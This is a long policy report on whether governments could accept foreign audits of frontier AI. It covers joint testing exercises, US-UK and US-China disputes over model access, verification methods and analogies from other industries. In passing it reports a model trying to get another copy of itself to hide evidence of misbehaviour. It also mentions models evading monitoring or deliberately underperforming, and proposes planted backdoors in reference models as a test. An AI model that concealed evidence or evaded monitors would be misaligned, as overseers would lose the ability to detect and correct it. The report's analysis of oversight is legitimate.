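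Countries are sometimes right to disagree about a result. One question in the exercise was supposed to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canadian testers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the request was no longer misuse there. A stricter testing protocol would not and should not remove this difference.

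Marking became harder when the institutes moved from chatbots to agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that two AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The humans also disagreed with each other about whether the same sequence of actions was harmful, including whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing their name. One model behaved safely in about 33% of tasks in its worst language and 57% in its best, but each figure came from a single run of 156 tasks.

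The hacking tests were more encouraging. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the AI Office's part in these tests, which it ran with the UK and Australia. All three started from the same settings and then changed one at a time. Different instructions had no significant effect overall, and doubling the limit on how much text the models could process hardly helped. More randomness in the answers hurt one model but not the other. These results may not apply to newer models that make better use of a higher limit. Chance also affected the results. On 45 of the 79 tasks in one test set, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Faults in the tests mattered too. One set of instructions misnamed a file, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail.

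None of the exercises tested whether institutes would agree on a verdict about a model. The pilot tested methods, using two tests that its organisers knew were probably too easy to tell strong models apart. In the later exercises, people marked individual answers and actions as pass or fail, but no two institutes independently weighed all the evidence and decided whether the model was safe enough to sell. Seah and colleagues say the test results were not their main focus. The United States was not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the hacking tests used some American government software.

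### What the institutes agree on

In February 2026 the network published what its members agree on about automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, and match their effort to the purpose of the test. They should also check for errors, estimate uncertainty, report each evaluation separately, write headline findings that non-specialists can understand, and consider different languages and cultures.

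These principles would have helped in the pilot, where the teams had to compare code to find out why their results differed. But the members left five questions open, including how to test whole AI systems, how flexible report templates should be, what evaluators should prioritise, and which information they should keep secret. They also didn't settle whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Governments' different views of the danger would matter most for this last question, even if they accepted each other's scores.

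The American government described the agreement more cautiously. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, called it a "preliminary consensus" and said the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The network's more detailed guidance followed in July. It covers automated tests of models but excludes tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results. METR's measurement of Sol was a test of an agent, so the guidance would not cover it. The members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

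### Auditing a company requires more judgment

An auditor who examines a company's controls has no equivalent of a benchmark and must decide which records to read, whom to interview, and how serious the findings are. The choice of records alone can change the result. Suppose the fictional developer Quillon made 1,000 safety decisions last year and broke its own rules in 20 of them. An auditor who reads 50 records at random has about a 35% chance of finding no violations. If two auditors each draw a separate random sample of 50, there is a 46% chance that one will report a violation and the other won't.

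Larger samples would reduce this problem, but the auditors could still disagree about what a violation means. METR's report on Sol, for example, describes incidents OpenAI had disclosed to it in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to have another copy of the model conceal the evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous behaviour. A different auditor could read the same incidents as evidence that the model was already learning to hide things. METR warned that future models might misbehave less visibly because they were better at evading monitoring. It said a traditional test before release can't settle this, since an auditor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

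Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something suspicious. This is sensible, because a company can prepare for a fixed checklist. But two audits of the same company will then seldom be identical, and a foreign government will need to see each auditor's reasoning to know why the audits differ.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

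Shared protocols are the most developed remedy. The network's guidance builds on NIST's draft guide to automated tests. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that a group called Evals-Consensus has also published recommendations, after experts revised their answers over several rounds. The pilot is good evidence that agreeing on details works, since fixing two of them nearly closed the gap between Singapore and the US.

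But auditors who share a method also share its flaws. If the required instructions suit one model badly, every auditor will underestimate that model and their results will still match. The network's guidance therefore recommends the same scoring for every model but allows different instructions when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. That is probably right for dangerous capabilities, but it brings back the differences in effort that separated the pilot's reading scores. Secrecy is another limit. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's institute contributed to a series by the network's members, favours openness but makes an exception for sensitive details such as test questions about weapons, and a second auditor can't repeat a test without the questions.

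Reference models would show whether auditors reach the correct result, as well as whether they agree. A neutral body could prepare a model with a known weakness, such as a hidden instruction that turns off its safeguards, and send copies to auditors in several countries. Llama partly served this purpose in the pilot because all three institutes could test the same published model. Nobody had planted a fault in it, though, so the pilot couldn't show which institute would have caught one. The neutral body would also have to replace its reference models regularly, because auditors would learn to recognise old ones, and an auditor that finds an obvious planted fault could still miss a subtle natural one.

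In a blind repeat test, a second auditor examines the same model without seeing the first auditor's results. This is the most direct way to learn whether two countries would reach the same verdict. The third joint exercise took a small step in this direction when the organisers kept the AI judges' marks apart from the main marking sheets so they would not influence the human markers. A full blind repeat would cost as much as the first audit and require the company to admit a second team, so governments could afford it only for a sample of audits.

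Auditor qualifications would help prevent errors caused by carelessness or ignorance. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and extra endorsements for specialties. An accreditor could check, for example, that auditors know how to separate practice questions from final ones. Qualifications would do less to prevent differences that arise when experts disagree about which choices to make. METR, an experienced evaluator, still produced three defensible numbers for one model.

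Tiedrich's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026) sets out a broader plan. It is an opinion article by an academic and consultant on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its disclaimer says it doesn't necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members. Tiedrich argues that countries with very different AI policies increasingly agree that today's evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. She thinks better evaluations would help all of them, even if only some made the tests compulsory. This is a good argument for research that governments could fund jointly, but it doesn't commit any of them to accept a foreign result.

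### How closely would two audits have to agree?

Before accepting foreign audits, a government would want to know how much scores vary between auditors, what share of known faults each auditor catches, how many false alarms each raises, and how often two auditors reach the same verdict.

The pilot gives a rough first estimate of how much scores vary between institutes. The three corrected maths results have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If that is typical, two institutes would differ by less than about 2.4 points 95% of the time. The same calculation for the reading test, where the institutes chose their own instructions, gives about 13 points. Three institutes are too few for a reliable estimate, and neither test measured anything dangerous. A reliable figure would help a government decide when to order another test. If the limit for a dangerous capability were 60 points, a spread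 of 13 points wouldn't matter if a foreign auditor reported 30, but it would be a good reason to test again if the auditor reported 55.

The joint exercises did not measure how many known faults each institute would catch. The nearest published figures show how often human markers and AI judges disagreed, but they cover only the marking of single answers, and the human markers could be wrong too.

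When governments decide whether to recognize each other's audits, the most important figure is how often their auditors reach the same verdict. This figure is easy to misread, because two auditors who each pass 95% of models at random will agree about 90% of the time. Governments should therefore measure how much more often auditors agree than they would by chance, and include enough dangerous models in the comparison to do so.

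To be 95% confident that two auditors disagree on fewer than one model in 20, a government would need both to audit the same 59 models without a single disagreement. If each audit cost $1 million, as in Quillon's case, the 118 audits would cost $118 million, and there are far fewer than 59 frontier developers. Governments could get figures sooner for parts of an audit by having several auditors test many reference models or review the same company records. For whole audits, they will probably have to decide whether to trust each other long before they have such statistics.

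## Will governments let foreign auditors examine their companies' models?

Two governments can compare their auditors' results only if both auditors have access to the same model. The developer's home government may object to giving a foreign auditor access, even if it wants the model audited. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers until it had tested them first, although Britain is one of its closest allies.

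### What an auditor needs to see

A frontier model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model, ignore the developer's rules and remove its safeguards. The weights are also easy to carry. Llama 3.1 405B, which American, British and Singaporean testers used in their 2024 pilot, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

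Auditors seldom need their own copy of a model. They can query it on the developer's computers. To study its inner workings, they can have the developer run the auditors' software on the weights and share the output. But a thorough audit still involves a lot of sensitive material.

| Material | Why the auditor wants it | What a hostile government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To study the model's inner workings and confirm which model is under test | Run or modify the model without the developer's consent |
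| Training records | To look for undisclosed training runs, or training on the test questions | Copy methods that took the developer years to find |
| Internal reports | To compare what staff knew with what the company told outsiders | Learn about weaknesses, incidents and future products |
| The model without safeguards | To find dangerous abilities that filters would hide | Use it for hacking or weapons research |

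A government's most obvious objection is the risk of espionage. An auditor could work for a foreign intelligence service, or come under pressure from one after the audit. Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights, because an auditor can't memorise 810 gigabytes of weights but might well remember a trick that halved the cost of training. Even a model's answers can be useful to a competitor. The US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", or training their own models on the answers of American ones, according to *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* in World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

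A model that is good at hacking raises a more urgent problem, because an auditor who removes its safeguards has a hacking tool and may also find software flaws that nobody has repaired yet. In May 2026, banks and other companies were hurrying to fix their networks after Anthropic's Mythos exposed major vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. A foreign government with the same model could have searched for the same flaws and attacked before the repairs were finished. So a government that becomes more alarmed about a model has more reason both to want it audited and to keep foreigners away from it.

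A government may also want to protect its bargaining advantage. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC in May that the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead". AsiaOne quotes him saying that the United States would put its practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese auditor inside an American company would find out how large the lead is. If it were smaller than China had assumed, the United States would lose some influence over the talks, even if the model were harmless.

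### The United States and Britain

In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign citizens' use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, then restored it some weeks later, according to World Journal. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes the measure as a block on releasing Anthropic's latest models "to any foreign national". Neither report gives a reason. A restriction based on nationality can also interfere with audits inside the United States. Read literally, this one would have excluded a British auditor at Anthropic's offices and any foreign engineer on an American auditor's staff.

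British testing depends on developers' consent, and the dispute over it became public in September. That month Henry de Zoete, director of the UK's AI Security Institute, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, but had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

By 25 September, Politico had reported that the White House was involved. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, from the Greek news site Enikos, describes Politico's sources as a senior US official and a person with knowledge of the matter. A British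 official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and the White House did not immediately respond.

The US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with its partners. This is a plausible reason, given the repairs that Mythos made necessary in May. But it justifies a delay only until American companies and agencies have fixed the flaws. If the United States kept a model from Britain long after that, a better explanation would be that it wanted a bargaining advantage.

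The official also said the request was existing policy for every new frontier model, while Business Standard calls it a change of policy. Both could be right if American testers had finished with Astra before the British received it, because the order of testing would not have caused a dispute then.

The request came at an awkward time for Britain because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, arguing that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety. His government replied that the institute was still working closely with the US government and with both companies.

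On 11 October the Telegraph, a British newspaper, reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, repeats the Telegraph's account. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request.

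None of these reports cites a published text of the request or of its withdrawal. It isn't clear whether the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The company said only that a set of US organisations had access to the model and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones. Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*) counts two occasions within a month on which Anthropic declined to submit a model, while the other reports identify one model. The reports also don't establish whether the institute later received Mythos 5.1, or whether the United States still expects to test new models first.

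Even so, an informal request seems to have been enough to put an ally's access in doubt. A British law requiring developers to cooperate would make such a request harder to comply with, because a company that did so could no longer legally sell the model in Britain, though it might still choose to leave the British market. The EU already has stronger powers, since the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. If Washington asked the developer to refuse, the company would have to choose between Washington's request and the Commission's demand.

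### The United States and China

The United States and China have no comparable testing relationship to restore. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Because AI is part of the trade talks, negotiators can offer concessions on one subject in exchange for progress on the other, but a tariff dispute could also delay work on AI safety.

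Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published an account of what the two presidents had agreed. Both accounts include a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version. The American version uses "super intelligence" for AI but otherwise differs little.

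Neither the United States nor China has explained publicly what counts as an incident. A narrow definition might cover only an attack on a power grid, while a broad one could include a stolen model or an AI agent that escapes from a test. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what either government would have to tell the other.

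In prepared remarks on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later.

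The written statements omit Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI, as VOA notes, and Bessent has described it in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second, narrower wording would allow AI to choose targets by itself in a small operation. China's public account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

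TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would check that the other was complying. None of these accounts mentions a written agreement on testing models. UDN reports that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, so the two sides may have discussed testing methods then.

### Methods, results and inspectors

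Bessent's statement was about exchanging methods. American officials could explain, for example, how they test whether a model can break into a computer network, and Chinese testers could try the procedure on Chinese models. The testers would not have to trust the Americans, because they would soon find out whether the test worked. The risk for the United States is that China would learn which dangers American officials test for and how developers could train a model to pass the tests.

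China would also need an organisation to receive and use the methods. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Since Chinese companies already have to test chatbots before launch, the regulator or its testing firms might use American methods more than the association would.

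To exchange results, each government would have to tell a rival what its tests had found, such as a model's hacking score or a record of its attempt to escape. The receiving government would have to trust that the results were real and complete. The two countries have announced no such exchange. Their incident channel could carry some of this information, but only after something had gone wrong.

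Admitting inspectors would go much further, because each side could then check the other's figures itself. No public account of the talks mentions inspections, and American officials seem firmly opposed to anything like them. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded to the September agreement by warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

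By early December, the two countries had publicly agreed only to talk and to warn each other about incidents, though the United States also expected them to exchange testing methods. The United States and Britain have gone much further. They have published joint test results, and British officials have tested American models before release.

### Ways to check a claim while seeing less

Governments could let foreign auditors check some claims without showing them everything. The methods below differ in what they prove, and an audit could combine several.

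| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves hidden | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site examination | The records and models the auditor saw support the company's claims | Anything the company keeps elsewhere | Routine in other industries; possible now for frontier AI |
| Jointly chosen auditors | Neither government picked the examiners alone | Most of the evidence, from both governments | Common in commercial disputes; little tried for AI |
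| Secure facility | How one model did on one set of tests | Weights from the auditor; questions from the developer | The parts exist; rivals would have to agree on the equipment |
| Digital fingerprint | Two files are identical | Everything about what the model can do | Mature and cheap |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A particular model gave particular answers | The weights | Experimental, and slow for large models |
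| Proof from a chip | Which software the chip was running | The data, and what other chips were doing | On sale, but its owner may be able to fake it |

In an on-site examination, auditors read records and test models at the company's offices, then leave with only their notes. Rival governments have accepted close inspection before. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, without needing the missiles' designs. AI is harder to monitor this way because missiles are large and leave by rail, while a company can copy a model to another building over a cable.

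Jointly chosen auditors would reduce the risk of spying. Each government might reject any candidate it distrusts, or both might accept a team from a third country. The auditors would see the sensitive material and give the two governments only an agreed set of findings. It would be hard to find people who understand frontier AI and whom both governments trust. Most experts have worked for a leading developer or hope to, and either government could threaten or recruit them later.

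A secure facility protects both sides' secrets. The developer brings the model, the auditor brings the test questions, and they load both onto computers with no outside connection. The computers run the test, staff from both sides check the output, and only the agreed results leave the room. The facility can also limit how much data anyone takes out. At 50 megabytes a day, an auditor would need about 44 years to remove the 810 gigabytes of Llama's weights, though the limit wouldn't protect a secret that fits in a few sentences.

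Britain has tried something similar with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's equipment and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw it. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff couldn't confirm that the code they had examined matched the software in British networks. The inspections exposed serious faults in Huawei's engineering but did not create lasting trust. In 2020, after new American sanctions on the company's chip supply, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks.

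A digital fingerprint, which cryptographers call a hash, could have solved part of that problem. A standard program turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. If a developer changes even one weight, the string changes completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. The auditor records the fingerprint of the model in the test, and an inspector later compares it with the fingerprint of the model on sale. But the fingerprint also changes if a company stores the weights less precisely to save money, and the inspector would then have to find out whether the change affected safety.

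A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that a particular model gave particular answers, without revealing the model's weights. The developer publishes the model's fingerprint, runs the model on the auditor's questions, and produces a mathematical proof that the auditor can check. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada produced such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, a thousand runs would take about ten days on the same equipment, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 31 times as large as the model they tested. Even a perfect proof shows only that the answers came from that model, not whether the model deliberately underperformed.

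Some chips can sign a statement about which software they are running, and an auditor can check the signature from anywhere. Cloud customers already use this method to check that nobody has tampered with their programs. It is much less reliable between rival governments, because the developer or its government physically controls the chip. In 2025, researchers extracted the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Governments may also distrust the manufacturer. That July, China's internet regulator summoned the US company Nvidia over suspected security backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building any. China would have little reason to trust a statement signed by an American chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one.

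All these methods begin with a model or a set of records that the developer has disclosed, so none of them reveals a second model in a data centre unknown to the auditor. Continuous monitoring of all of a company's computers might reveal one, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that level of assurance infeasible.

### The case against relying on a rival

Governments have strong reasons to distrust a rival's audits. A government that wants to cheat can show auditors a safe model and keep a dangerous one for its armed forces. It can also order its own citizens to lie, and an auditor who lives there may not dare to refuse. Foreign inspectors would reduce the second problem, but each document they saw would help their own government's spies. The United States and China argued for more than a decade over inspections of Chinese companies' financial auditors, whose files are much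 less sensitive than a frontier model.

Verification also has to be more reliable when a government has more to gain from cheating. In an invented example, a government gains $1 billion if it breaks a promise undetected and loses $4 billion in trade if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 20%. If cheating instead gave it a military advantage worth $100 billion, inspectors would have to catch it more than 96% of the time to deter it. Today's methods are nowhere near that reliable, so a government that expects AI to decide the next war should not accept a rival's audit as proof that the rival has no dangerous models.

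### The case for limited checks

A developer would gain little from breaking most promises, such as a promise to fix a filter or to test each new model for help with biological weapons. An inspection with a 30% chance of exposing the lie could therefore be enough to deter it. Each government also wants the other's models to be under control, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in the other. Each therefore has a reason to help its rival find faults, even if it can't verify that the rival fixed them.

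American testers can already learn a lot about Chinese models without sending inspectors. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and test it. Most leading American companies keep their weights secret, so Chinese testers can do much less with American models. Published weights don't include the training records or internal reports that an audit of the company would cover, and the developer may have a more capable model that it hasn't released.

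Limited checks would also make the incident channel more useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either country could assure the other that a break-in by its AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A telephone call wouldn't prove much. But American developers could keep records of what their agents did and send China only a fingerprint of each day's records, which would reveal nothing by itself. After a break-in, the United States could hand over that day's records, and China could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten them since. The records might still have been false from the start, or someone might have given the order by other means, but China would have evidence to examine before it decided how to respond.

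## How has mutual recognition fared in other industries when governments judged risks differently?

Governments were deciding whether to rely on each other's safety checks long before frontier AI existed. Five cases, involving computer security, aircraft, medicines, company accounts and beef, show what happened when governments disagreed about a risk or doubted each other's inspectors. They also help settle whether a government that relies on a foreign check must share the other government's risk tolerance or only trust its competence.

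### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the product's design and development more closely, but a higher level doesn't guarantee that the product is harder to break into.

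Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), a company can use one certificate in many countries. In September 2026 it had 36 members. Half, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, issue certificates, and the other half, including the UK, only accept them. China isn't a member. Pakistan accepts certificates and India issues them, so the arrangement covers two governments with a long history of armed conflict. But members can refuse a certificate if accepting it would break their own laws or if the product will handle classified information, so Pakistan risks little by accepting India's certificates.

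A country that wants to issue certificates must first let other members observe its work. Under the CCRA's *Operating Procedures* (2004), foreign experts with at least two years' experience as certifiers visit for two weeks. They examine at least two real certifications, according to *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) from CSEC, the Swedish government's certification body. Members also reassess existing issuers from time to time.

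These checks did not create enough confidence in certificates at the higher levels. The original 2000 arrangement covered certificates up to EAL4. Its 2014 replacement covers them only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity office, BSI. If a German laboratory tests a product to EAL4, other members have to accept the result only as far as EAL2. The main exception is for products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed list of requirements that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product.

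The members agreed on this direction in Paris in September 2012. Their *Vision Statement* called for comparable and reproducible results and said recognition should rest on the "achievable common level". Every member supported the shared profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit, according to the CCRA. Slides from CARDIS (2012), a smart card conference, give a technical reason for the limit: EAL4 might not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blogger at the testing company atsec inferred that some nations had stopped trusting others' certificates at the higher levels. Atsec sells these evaluations and the post is openly hostile to the reform, but the inference fits what the members did.

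A smaller group of European governments kept recognizing each other's smart card certificates at a higher level. They trusted each other further on smart cards because their specialists had spent years comparing known attacks and agreeing how difficult each one was, so two laboratories that reported EAL4 for a card had done similar work.

Two later events show how much recognition depends on governments. In 2019 the UK stopped issuing certificates because it thought testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security, according to the CCRA's *News and Events*. It still accepts other countries' certificates, perhaps partly because it doesn't rely on them much. Then an EU scheme barred EU members' national certification bodies from issuing new certificates after 27 February 2026 and passed the work to private certifiers. The CCRA accepts only certificates that a government issues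 or supervises, so Sweden's CSEC now licenses the private certifiers and reviews each certificate before it can carry the CCRA mark. If CSEC finds a problem, the certificate remains valid in the EU, but other CCRA members don't have to accept it.

An AI arrangement built the same way would probably begin with something like a level 1 audit, which would save some repeated work but do little for a government that fears deception. In *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, Kallberg (2012) named three problems for the Common Criteria: a rigid framework, rapid changes in technology, and the growing military use of cyberspace. All three problems would be worse for AI.

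### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under a 2011 agreement between the EU and the United States, the regulator in the country where a company designs an aircraft leads its certification. The other regulator reviews selected parts and then issues its own approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads for Boeing aircraft. AINonline's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Patrick Ky, then head of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told the European Parliament that the agreement had led to less and less European involvement in projects the FAA had approved.

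The FAA approved the first 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and EASA followed less than three weeks later. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Because EASA trusted the FAA, European passengers also depended on Boeing's checks of its own aircraft.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European regulator, EASA, did so on 12 March. The US regulator, the FAA, first said it saw no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March. The regulators began with much the same evidence, so the different dates probably reflect how much proof each wanted before acting.

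AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists four conditions that EASA then set for the aircraft's return. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, EASA had to approve Boeing's design changes itself and finish its own extended design review, and pilots had to receive adequate training. EASA's *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* describes more than 20 months of analysis, while the FAA remained the primary certification authority. EASA also ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions.

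The FAA lifted its ban on the 737 Max on 18 November 2020. Brazil and Canada approved the aircraft next (Business Traveler USA, *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies*, 2021), and EASA followed on 27 January 2021, 70 days after the FAA. EASA wrote its own safety directive instead of adopting the FAA's. A related directive for foreign airlines flying to Europe (EASA, 2021) barred the aircraft from a type of landing approach that depends on very precise navigation. China's regulator waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Trade tensions may have lengthened that delay, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

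The crashes led Europe to rely less on the FAA, but the 2011 agreement remained in force. Ky said EASA would make its own assessment of US aircraft and get more involved in safety-critical systems, which he warned would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*. EASA made the change because it had lost confidence in how the FAA supervised Boeing. A disagreement over acceptable risk doesn't explain it, since both regulators wanted to prevent crashes and used similar rules.

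EASA could step in because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots. A government that relied entirely on foreign AI audits might find, after a serious incident, that it had nobody who could repeat them. Regulators could also keep every MAX grounded while they investigated, but no government can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights.

### Inspections of drug factories

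The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and European inspectorates often used to inspect the same medicine factories for the same things, such as cleanliness, record-keeping and whether each batch matched its specification. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to stop duplicating this work after a three-year trial. The trial ended without the FDA accepting Europe's inspection systems in general, and the arrangement for medicines never came into operation.

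Under the 1998 agreement, each side had to judge whether the other's regulatory system was equivalent to its own. A 2012 US law narrowed the question by allowing the FDA to rely on a foreign inspectorate capable of inspecting to US requirements. From May 2014, FDA staff observed European officials auditing the inspectorates of EU member states, and European officials assessed the FDA.

The two sides signed a new agreement in March 2017. When it began to operate that November, the FDA recognised eight national inspectorates. It added the others as it finished assessing them, and by July 2019 it recognised those of all 28 countries then in the EU. Reaching that point took 21 years from the first agreement, including five years of close mutual assessment.

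Mutual recognition helps by freeing inspectors to go where they can learn more. Suppose the FDA can make 900 factory visits a year and uses 200 of them to repeat European inspections. If it accepts the European reports instead, it can use those 200 visits for factories in countries whose inspectors it knows less well, without hiring anyone.

Recognition under the agreement is limited. The FDA reads a European inspector's report and decides for itself whether the factory meets US requirements. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it sees a reason to. The agreement initially excluded some products, including vaccines, medicines made from human plasma, and veterinary medicines, but the two sides extended it to veterinary medicines in 2023.

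The agreement also leaves each side free to decide which medicines to allow. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it removed a protein from patients' brains, which might slow the disease. Six months later the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it because the evidence did not show that the benefits outweighed the risks, which included swelling and bleeding in the brain. The two regulators relied on each other's factory inspections even while they disagreed about the drug, which is the clearest evidence in the five cases that recognition can work without shared risk tolerance.

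Like drug inspectors, AI auditors could watch each other work before relying on each other's reports. But the rules for making medicines were decades old when the FDA began its assessments, and inspectors on both sides already agreed on what a well-run factory looked like. AI auditors don't yet have that kind of agreement about what a well-run frontier developer looks like.

### The auditors of Chinese companies

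Since the Enron accounting scandal, US law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect every firm, American or foreign, that audits companies listed on American stock exchanges. Many Chinese companies began listing in New York, but China refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. It said the audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections on its territory violated its sovereignty. In 2013 the two sides agreed that the PCAOB could request documents for investigations into suspected misconduct, but the agreement did not allow routine inspections.

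The governments worried about different harms. The United States wanted to protect investors from fraud, and it had good reason to after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin admitted in 2020 that it had invented about $300 million in sales. China was more concerned about what American officials might learn. The European Commission was willing to rely on Chinese supervisors when the United States was not, and in January 2011 it found China's system for supervising auditors equivalent to the EU's.

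In December 2020 the United States adopted a law that would stop trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Around 200 Chinese companies were at risk. In April 2022 China proposed to drop a rule under which Chinese regulators had to lead any on-site inspection. On 26 August the two sides signed an agreement that let the PCAOB see complete files, interview staff, and choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting China. Inspectors could view some sensitive details, such as personal data, but not take them away.

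More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received full access, which removed the immediate threat of delisting. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits. This shows that the inspectors could find and publish embarrassing problems. But eight audits are too small a sample to describe Chinese auditing in general, especially since the PCAOB chooses some audits for their risk.

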